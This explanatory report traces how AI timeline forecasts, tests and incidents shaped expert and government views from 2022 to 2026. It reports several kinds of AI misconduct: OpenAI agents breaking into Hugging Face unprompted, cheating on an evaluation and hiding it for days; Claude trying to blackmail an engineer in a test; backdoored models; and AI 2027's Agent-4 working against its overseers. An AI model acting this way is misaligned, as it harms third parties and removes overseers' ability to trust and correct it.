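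Severin Field asked 111 AI experts more directly about their reasons in a survey published in 2025 as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Their answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that people may be unable to control. Of the respondents, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

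Field suggests that safety advocates should begin by explaining the concepts. That might help, but scepticism could be the reason some people don't know the concepts, since people who think the danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it. By the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, the sceptics had read a great deal and could state the other side's case, but they still weren't convinced.

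In 2022 Vael Gates, then at Stanford, interviewed 97 researchers who had presented work at major machine-learning conferences, explained the main arguments about AI risk to them and discussed their objections. Some thought AGI was too far away to worry about, and others thought developers would test a system before relying on it or could turn it off. A capability forecast could answer only the first of these objections. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% of those who replied said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

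These are self-reports without a control group, and some people may have wanted to please an interviewer they liked. Even so, the effect is much bigger than the randomised trials found with short texts. Gates got it by talking through arguments and objections with one person at a time. The results also suggest that many more researchers change their beliefs than change their work.

People who already work on safety have doubts about the arguments too. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, included only people who took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Some thought the field had made the mistake of relying too much on theoretical argument, and others said advocates had put people off with extreme views. One participant,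 Daniel Filan, thought human-level AI within ten years was possible but didn't expect a precise probability to add much.

Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes an even wider split among 50 Nordic researchers and experts who answered a newspaper's questions. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at between 60% and 80%, while others thought the evidence for one was very weak. A third group said nobody knew enough to estimate the chance.

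### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind today's language models, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer did. He then wrote on Twitter that his new estimate was 5 to 20 years, though he didn't have much confidence in it.

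Hinton's explanation began with what language models could already do. He was struck that Google's PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. He also told MIT Technology Review that a large language model had at most about a trillion connections, compared with roughly 100 trillion in a human brain, yet GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any one person. After decades of assuming that the brain learned better than artificial networks, he now thought the networks might have the better learning method. Another advantage of digital models is that many copies can learn different things and share all of it almost immediately.

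Hinton had therefore arrived at his new timeline himself, from surprising results and an idea about why they had happened. He didn't describe being persuaded by a forecast.

Hinton had already accepted the main argument about control by 2015. In a New Yorker article that year about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he said he didn't expect such AI before 2070. He also pointed out that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, yet he carried on with his research. By 2023 he had added some detail, such as the worry that an AI able to set its own intermediate goals would find that gaining more control helps with almost anything.

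That earlier record makes Hinton's case useful. He already believed the argument when his timeline shortened by decades, and he then left his job and started warning people. The shorter timeline seems to have mattered a great deal to him, although he got it from using and thinking about models. He was also 75 and close to retirement, so leaving Google was a smaller sacrifice for him than it would have been for a researcher of 30.

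Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, revised his forecast in a similar way. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could come within two decades, possibly within a few years. He attributed the change to ChatGPT and later models.

Bengio set out his argument about control separately, in a May 2023 essay called *How Rogue AIs May Arise*. The argument doesn't depend on when AI will match people. He argued that brains are biological machines, so a computer could in principle match them. A computer that learned as well as a person would probably do better overall, since it could read faster, remember more and exchange information with other computers more quickly. If somebody gave it a goal that differed even slightly from what people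 wanted, it might protect itself to achieve that goal. A malicious person could also tell it to do harm.

He has also written about how hard it is for researchers to accept that their own work might be dangerous. If that held him back before 2023, a better argument might not have helped much, but a model he could talk to may have been harder to ignore.

LeCun had the same expertise and could use the same models, but he dismissed the warnings in 2023. He thought language models lacked abilities that human-level intelligence would need, and that engineers could design safe systems once they knew what those systems looked like. So people who know the technology about equally well can react differently to a surprisingly capable model, depending on whether they think the result will generalise and whether they already suspect that control will be difficult.

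### Insiders and forecasters in 2026

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatures show public support for the letter, but they are little evidence of what persuaded people to sign. Employees can use models that the public hasn't seen, they hear their colleagues' forecasts, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month. Any of these could have persuaded a signatory, or they might have been worried for years and had no letter to sign until then.

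Expert opinion moved again in November 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers had spent 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data and talking to about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

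Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, including Kokotajlo, named this study in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) as the biggest single reason they changed their forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term roughly means AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers. In the update, they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

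They started by working out how much of the speed-up came from AI. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling, measured on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is

$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$$

which agrees with the figure of 1.7 that they used. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026. They then threw out the simulated futures that didn't match it, and the median date in those that remained was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

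The starting figure could easily be too high. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If AI caused 80% of that 1.4 speed-up, its contribution would be about 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected an effect between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, so he would have had little reason to be surprised.

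Readers couldn't check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement, arguing that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster too (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The details that would make a warning more convincing might therefore also bring the danger closer.

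So the experts who revised their views were mostly trusting METR. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks they should have revised them months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing about themselves. He notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks before. Some people had presumably discounted the claim because it came from a company with products to sell, then took it seriously when METR confirmed it. That is reasonable, and it fits what the Forecasting Research Institute found about people trusting their own side.

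METR's report can't explain all of the alarm, because Paul Christiano was worried before it came out. In September, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was in the news, Christiano already saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). By November, when he gave his six-month warning, he also wanted companies to pause, as Mowshowitz reports. METR's report may have made him more worried.

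Most of the people who revised their timelines were in the same position. Kokotajlo pushed his dates back in 2025, then began to bring them forward again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He seems to have thought throughout that superintelligence was dangerous. In November he came to see the danger as more urgent, and the group now called for an immediate pause or a substantial slowdown.

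Some people who reject a forecast's timeline still worry about the danger it describes. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told The Independent (*AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*) that he disagreed with the timeline in *AI 2027* but thought AI could be humanity's last technology if nobody works out how to make it safe.

Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had been sceptical, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mother Jones found that some other sceptical observers had partly changed their minds. Others remained sceptical. OpenAI's data, published later in November, showed only a small increase in the rate at which its models were improving. Naam thinks the gap between forecasts and what AI does in real research is growing, and urges forecasters to rely on company data now that some exists.

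### How far to trust people's reasons

People are often wrong about why they did something. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the pair's position.

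A researcher who says ChatGPT changed her mind may be making a similar mistake. Perhaps she had grown uneasy over several years, or three friends had become worried in the same month, and ChatGPT was the easiest part to remember. Citing ChatGPT also sounds more respectable than saying she followed her friends.

A journalist recorded what Hinton thought in 2015, so we don't have to rely on his memory of it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) also records a earlier view, and corrects it. The old estimate was that AI's time horizon on large software tasks with easily checked results would be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and the new one is around 20 times. In this case, seeing what models could do changed the forecast. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a combative post against short timelines, now has a note near the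 top that reads "It looks like I was wrong!" The post still shows the earlier view, but the note doesn't explain what changed the writer's mind.

People who didn't change their minds leave fewer records. Suppose that 1,000 researchers try a new model and 50 become worried. If 20 of those 50 write about it, and only 5 of the other 950 explain why their views stayed the same, then 80% of the published accounts come from people who became worried, even though only 5% of the researchers did. Journalists add to this bias because a change of mind makes a better headline than an unchanged view. Defense One's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026), for example, has an expert's admission in its headline.

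Interviewers also tend to find people who have something alarming to say. In 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk, published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda put it at at least 10%. Palisade acknowledges that the group isn't representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found participants through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to accept, and many participants worked on safety. One participant, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her too, because an AI company pays her.

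A better study would start before researchers changed their minds. AI Impacts could ask a few hundred of them for their timelines, their estimates of risk and what would make them more worried, and return to the same people every six months. Dafoe did something like this for himself when he set his Go trigger. Surveying a few hundred people, including those who haven't spoken publicly about their views, would show whether timelines usually shorten before concern rises or whether both change together after a new model comes out.

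## How governments used forecasts from 2023 to 2025

Governments leave better records than researchers do. Their papers, speeches and hearings are dated, so we can check whether a forecast appears in them and what the government did next. It is harder to tell what officials believed, because they can cite a forecast they doubt or act on one they never mention.

The clearest before-and-after evidence comes from US local government. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and another 504 a year later, after its release.

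| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| The same, Republicans only | 43% | 68% |
| The same, Democrats only | 75% | 84% |
| AI's effect on the US up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's effect on the US up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. It also didn't come from a change in the mix of parties, since the second sample contained slightly more Republicans.

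Officials probably also became more pessimistic about AI's effects, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that their support for regulation rose. In their main analysis, Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in what officials expected AI to do to jobs, surveillance or the risk of war between 2025 and 2050, or in their support for particular policies. But that analysis counted "don't know" as a neutral answer. When the researchers instead estimated those answers from people's other responses, the officials surveyed in 2023 were significantly more pessimistic about the economy, democracy and misinformation.

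None of this required a timeline. ChatGPT demonstrated what AI could do, but the news in early 2023 was also full of experts' warnings, and the survey can't separate their effects. In a small experiment within the survey, a random group of officials read that some children born in their community today might still be alive in 2100, then gave their view of AI's effects up to that year. The reminder made no significant difference and, if anything, their answers were slightly more positive.

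Supporting regulation also required little of these officials. Most thought their own local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half felt too poorly informed to make such decisions.

### What the Bletchley papers relied on

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, announced that Britain would host the first international summit on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park that November. In late October his government published several papers explaining why the subject deserved the delegates' attention.

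The science and technology department's discussion paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, came closest to extrapolating trends. Officials attributed progress to more computing power, more data and better algorithms, and expected further gains if those inputs kept growing. They also warned that developers can't reliably predict which new abilities a larger model will have, and they didn't commit to a date for human-level AI.

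The Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios set in 2030 for *Future Risks of Frontier AI*. The scenarios differed in how capable and safe AI had become, who controlled it and how widely people used it. In one of them, AI had proved disappointing. Officials intended the scenarios for testing policies and didn't assign them probabilities. They concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, which is much easier to defend than a forecast that such a threat will appear.

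The paper with the most definite end date, 2025, also covered the shortest period. It assessed generative AI with help from the intelligence agencies and predicted that the technology would mostly amplify existing threats.

When Sunak presented the papers, he quoted a statement from hundreds of experts that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no date or probability. He told the public not to lose sleep over the danger because experts disagreed about whether it was real. He also declined to rush into regulation, and announced an AI Safety Institute that would test new models.

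At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but gave no timeline. Leading companies agreed to let governments test their models, and the delegates commissioned a scientific review, which Bengio later chaired.

The British papers contained forecasts, mostly as trends and scenarios, but the public case for acting relied more on expert testimony and on how little anyone knew. Ignorance is a good reason to set up an institute that takes measurements, but a much weaker reason for an expensive policy such as limiting the size of models.

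The papers can't have persuaded Sunak to hold the summit, because he announced it more than four months before they came out. He met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic two weeks before the announcement. If a forecast influenced him, he may well have heard it in a meeting like that one, which left little public record.

### Imminent AGI as a reason to race

Officials in Washington who came to expect AGI soon often concluded that the US had to build it first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that spread in policy circles after ChatGPT's release: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would keep a decisive advantage. The Biden administration therefore concentrated on slowing China by restricting its access to advanced chips.

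The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chip exports in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. But one of the people whose work led to them, Jason Matheny, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. Some people were both concerned about advanced AI and keen to stay ahead of China. Transformer acknowledges that its main funder has also funded some of the organisations in this story.

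Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling future AI systems, made the fullest case for a race in his essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. His forecast uses a quantity called effective computing power, which combines the computation that goes into training a model with improvements in the algorithms. He estimated that each was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. Together that gives

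$$10^{0.5} \times 10^{0.5} = 10 \text{ times a year}$$

or 10,000 times over the four years from 2023 to 2027. He allowed for anything from a thousand to a million times.

To turn this into a capability forecast, Aschenbrenner looked at the previous jump of about that size, from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023. He likened it to the difference between a preschooler and a clever high-school student. He argued that another such jump, along with changes that let a chatbot do long tasks on its own, could plausibly produce an AI able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Companies could then run huge numbers of these AI researchers, which he thought might improve algorithms by five orders of magnitude in a year or less, rather than the ten years it would have taken at the earlier rate.

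The weakest step is the comparison with schoolchildren, because another 10,000-fold increase needn't buy the same gain in ability as the last one.

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, in something like the Manhattan Project. Safety was part of his argument. He thought private companies couldn't protect their models from Chinese spies, and that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of that lead to make its systems safe. He also wanted a trillion-dollar expansion of computing power and electricity. Transformer reports that soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

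In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The timing and the analogy are consistent with the commissioners having read Aschenbrenner's essay, which was much discussed by then.

But the commissioners didn't name Aschenbrenner in the recommendation or give a date for AGI, and they left out his idea of using part of the lead to work on safety. They may have taken his reason to hurry, but nothing in the recommendation establishes that, and they could have found it elsewhere. In 2021 a national commission on AI under Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had already called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI because of China's progress.

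Congress had not set up the programme by the end of 2025. The closest thing to it was Donald Trump's Genesis Mission, which he launched that November and compared to the Manhattan Project. Its purpose is to use AI in scientific research, not to build AGI.

### AI 2027 and the vice president

Like Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and his co-authors based their forecast, *AI 2027*, on automated AI research, which they described month by month. In their scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each AI model to help develop the next. A multiplier, $m$, measures how many times faster the company improves its algorithms than it would without AI, so a year's worth of algorithmic progress without AI takes $12/m$ months.

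| Model in the story | Multiplier | Time taken for a year of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1, 2026 | 1.5 | 8 months |
| Agent-3, March 2027 | 4 | 3 months |
| Agent-4, September 2027 | 50 | About a week |

Agent-3 codes better than any human, and OpenBrain runs many copies of it. But the multiplier reaches only 4, because the copies have to wait for experiments to run and aren't especially good at choosing them. Agent-4 is better than people at AI research as a whole, so the multiplier rises much further.

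By this stage OpenBrain's staff can hardly follow the research. China has stolen an earlier model and is close behind. Then researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, and a committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using it.

The story has two endings. In one, the committee carries on because China is so close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and the AI systems eventually kill everyone. In the other, the committee restricts Agent-4 and has the company build models whose reasoning people can read, while the government pools the computing power of American companies to keep the US lead. People survive, but a handful of them control superintelligence. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast on the group's later work, sum up the endings as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

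In February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. On 15 May, Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for The New York Times in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. A few days later, at the US embassy to the Vatican, Vance told Douthat that he had read the scenario but had not listened to the interview (Douthat, *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*).

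Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He wondered whether China would carry on if the US paused, and whether Americans would then find themselves "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

Some people who followed the exchange thought the scenario had failed if it was meant to make a senior official take a pause seriously, because he came away worrying about losing to China. A reader could easily take that worry from the plot, in which Chinese spies steal a model, the rivalry drives most of the decisions, and the US stays ahead even in the ending where people survive.

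Others thought it was a remarkable success. Washington had treated each new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, so it was already a shift for Vice President Vance not to dismiss a pause out of hand. In *AI #117*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) summed up Vance's comments on AI as "Remarkably good thoughts!"

There is little evidence for either reading. Douthat, not Vance, raised the idea of a pause. Nobody seems to have asked Vance the same question in March, before the scenario existed, and he might have given the same answer then. He also didn't say whether he believed the scenario's dates. The interview does show that the scenario had reached him and that China was the first obstacle he mentioned.

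His worry also follows from the scenario's numbers. If both countries have AI that speeds up research fiftyfold and only the US pauses, China makes about four years of ordinary progress in one month. Research that fast would make a pause more valuable, because people would need the time to regain control, but it would also put a country that paused alone much further behind. Someone who accepts the whole forecast therefore needs a way to get China to pause too.

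*AI 2027* didn't recommend one at the time, and it states that neither of its endings is a recommendation. The same team's own proposal came out in July 2026, more than a year after Vance's interview, and would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox describe it as a verified deal between the US and China. On a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, the hosts and Kokotajlo discussed how the two countries might make their AI research transparent enough to prevent a race, and this at least addresses the question Vance asked.

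In 2025 the Trump administration seemed to favor racing over pausing. Its AI action plan, published that July and titled *Winning the Race*, recommended research on how to understand and control AI systems, and tests for national security risks, but no pause. An official convinced by *AI 2027* might well have asked for that research and those tests, but so might one who had never heard of it. Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Vance told the heads of AI companies to stop if they were building Frankenstein, though he had also said that Americans shouldn't be scared of anything.

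Marcus writes in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that another official, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, was furious at having been misled when Kokotajlo later pushed his timeline back. Marcus had criticised the scenario from the start, which may have influenced how he described Krishnan's mood.

### The House hearing of June 2025

On 25 June 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. The committee deals with competition from China, so the hearing was an unlikely place for members to bring up loss of control of AI.

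One of the witnesses, Mark Beall, had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon. In written testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, he said the US was in two races with China. He thought America could win the first, for commercial and military advantage, but the second, towards superintelligence, "cannot be won – only survived". Two of his three recommendations were meant to help America beat China, by protecting its technology from theft and by promoting that technology through deregulation and faster adoption. The third was to prepare for superintelligence through narrow talks with China and perhaps a treaty. He gave no date for superintelligence.

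Jack Clark, by then head of policy at Anthropic, told the committee that "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. One member then asked whether outside checks on AI safety should be compulsory. Clark thought it was too early to say, because experts first had to agree on the tests. He said they should ideally do so within a year, since powerful AI might arrive soon after that. He used his forecast to set a deadline for designing tests, but not to ask for a law.

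Mowshowitz watched the video and summarised each member's questions (as thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*). Sorting the 14 members by whether they raised loss of control, competition with China or both gives this count:

| What they raised | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Dunn, Tokuda | 2 |
| Both | Krishnamoorthi, Moran | 2 |
| Competition with China | Moolenaar, Moulton, Johnson, Torres, Hinson, Nunn | 6 |
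| Neither | Carson, LaHood, Brown, Khanna | 4 |

Four members raised loss of control and eight raised competition with China. This count relies on Mowshowitz's summary, which may contain errors. For example, it attributes the question about compulsory checks to a member called Connor, while Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* credits Ro Khanna. Some cases are also debatable. Neal Dunn asked what strategic mistakes Congress might make in a world with AGI, and the witness who answered talked about export controls and overregulation. Competition with China would probably lead by more if measured by speaking time, since Mowshowitz found that most of the talk was about the need to win.

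The four who raised loss of control were two Democrats and two Republicans. Dunn asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer, and about research on models that behave normally until something triggers hidden behaviour. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a film clip of a rogue AI army. Jill Tokuda quoted Beall's testimony and asked whether any country, including the US, might lose control of its own systems. Only Nathaniel Moran asked about AI systems that do their own research and development, the mechanism in *AI 2027*. Laboratory tests, a film and another witness seem to have prompted these questions at least as much as capability forecasts did.

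Moran also asked what the US needed most to win the race, and which line China must not be allowed to cross. Beall's answer was automated AI research. He was treating the mechanism by which people might lose control of AI as something to stop China from getting.

Dusty Johnson told the witnesses that their testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He also warned that losing the race could trigger a global crisis, and asked about the dangers of building data centres abroad. A survey that asked only how worried he was would have counted him as a success for AI safety, even though he was worried about losing the race. Ritchie Torres predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century, and asked Clark what he thought of the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Torres's view is close to Aschenbrenner's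 argument, but the essay was a year old by then, and he could have heard the same argument from many other sources.

Members may also talk about China for tactical reasons. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it's an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". A member who mainly feared losing control of AI might therefore present the problem as a race with China.

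The hearing is good evidence that members of both parties were willing to raise loss of control in public. According to Transformer, this would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. But we can't infer much from the hearing about what had changed their minds, or whether anything had. Staff often draft members' questions, and each member has only a few minutes, which encourages striking lines. Tokuda also probably couldn't have quoted Beall if nobody had invited Beall to the hearing. To trace the influence of *AI 2027*, we would at least want to know what the same members had asked about AI before April 2025.

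Bills are somewhat better evidence of priorities. Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values. But that week he and the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced a different bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop the federal government from using Chinese AI models.

Six days after the hearing, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure meant to stop states from regulating AI for years. The vote is weak evidence that the hearing influenced Congress. Several Republican senators, including Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, reportedly wrote to their leader against the measure on the day of the hearing, and the governor of Arkansas attacked it in a newspaper that week. Many opponents wanted to protect states' powers, or state laws on matters such as children's online safety, and could oppose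 the measure for those reasons without any view on when AGI would arrive.

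## What moved governments in 2026

In 2025 officials heard many forecasts about AI, but outside laboratory tests they had seen little of the behaviour that safety researchers warned about. Between April and November 2026 there were more forecasts, a demonstration, a serious incident and a series of warnings from people inside AI companies. These events weren't randomly assigned to different governments, so the year is much weaker evidence than an experiment would be. But the dates rule out some causes, since a bill from July can't be a response to a resignation in September.

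| Date in 2026 | What happened | Kind of evidence or response |
|---|---|---|
| April | The UK's AI Security Institute publishes test results for Claude Mythos Preview | Demonstration |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Incident |
| By 24 July | Two members of Congress propose a "kill switch" law | Response |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Insider's warning, with a risk forecast |
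| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley writes to OpenAI about the breach | Response |
| 16 September | Geoffrey Hinton briefs members of Congress | Expert's warning, with a timeline |
| 29 September | AI companies sign a White House accord | Response |
| 30 September | Daniel Kokotajlo testifies to a Senate subcommittee | Capability forecast joined to the incident |
| 22 November | Alexandr Wang of Meta warns about superintelligence | Insider's warning, with a capability forecast |

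### The breach and the first bill

The April tests are the hardest event to connect to any decision. Governments learned what a current model could do under test from the Mythos results of the AI Security Institute, which Sunak had announced in 2023 under an earlier name. But when American lawmakers explained their alarm that autumn, they mostly talked about the breach and the insiders. Officials may have given the tests more attention. In early August the US government introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models before release, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). That could have been a reaction to test results, the July breach, or both.

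The breach happened while OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with about 10,000 agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. No human had told them to attack Hugging Face. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that about 1,200 of the agents had joined a shared message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack, as Liu reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). He also said the agents had found ways to cheat on the evaluation and spent days trying to hide it.

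By 24 July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran had proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, describes it as a response to the breach. The bill would require the largest AI companies to build a way to shut their models down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. They proposed it more than six weeks before Coxon resigned.

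In September, Lieu said the incident showed how quickly some AI risks can go from imagined scenarios to real events, according to Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*. Both sponsors were already interested in the subject. Lieu had long pushed for AI regulation, and Moran had asked at the June 2025 House hearing about AI systems that do their own research. The breach gave them a reason to legislate, but their bill is weaker evidence of persuasion than one from two newcomers would have been.

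Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was less persuaded by the case for new rules. He argued that existing cybersecurity laws are probably sufficient, as Bolt (2026) reports in *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need*. He had probably thought about the breach more than almost anyone outside OpenAI, and he could still treat it as a kind of hacking that the law already covers.

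### Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. When he left on 8 September, he gave up his equity and wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed him. This insider warning was also a dated forecast of risk.

Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action within three days. Most were Democrats. Johnny Olszewski of Maryland said, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency." Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Moran, who had already backed the kill switch, was more cautious and wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

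These members explained why they wanted to act, but they didn't say they had changed their minds, and some may have been worried for years. The midterm elections were also eight weeks away.

Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, gave the most detailed reasons. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September, he wrote that "new, disturbing evidence" about the breach had led him to investigate, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. He called the company reckless for continuing its tests after noticing rogue behaviour. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* reports that the letter also cited a forecast by three Anthropic researchers, who had that week put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

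The same forecast put some people off. The senior Democrat on one committee, who spoke to Solender anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, partly because their own staff would then not have to learn about the subject.

### Leaders who were not persuaded

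Those who controlled the House's schedule showed much less urgency. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that, with four working days left before the House broke up for the elections, a group of Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the break until the House had passed AI safeguards. Johnson refused to hurry, telling CNN that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China".

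On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said that "warning bells are ringing louder than they ever have" and asked for a classified briefing for all senators.

President Trump replied on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that he called the demands for restrictions "a sick conspiracy" the same day. Like Johnson, he argued that America must not lose a technological contest, an argument that does not require doubting the capability forecasts.

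### Hinton's briefing

On 16 September Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, held a private briefing for senators of both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as the physicist Max Tegmark, Hinton, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the breach.

Hinton told members of Congress they had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to put safeguards in place. He said that predictions used to put superintelligence 30 or 50 years away, then 10 or 20, and that many researchers now said only a few. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that he also called the breach a "little Chernobyl".

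The year in Hinton's warning was the time Congress had to act, not the time until superintelligence. In the lead-time terms used earlier, it was $T - B$, the time left before work has to start. If superintelligence were three years away, his deadline would imply that the safeguards take about two years to build. He didn't break it down this way, and a senator who disagreed about either number would get a different deadline.

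Sanders said after the briefing that he saw a growing sense of urgency among members, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*. He had organised the briefing and was about to propose a ban on superintelligence, so he isn't a neutral judge of how well it went. The briefing was private, and there is no public record of what the other senators thought before or after it.

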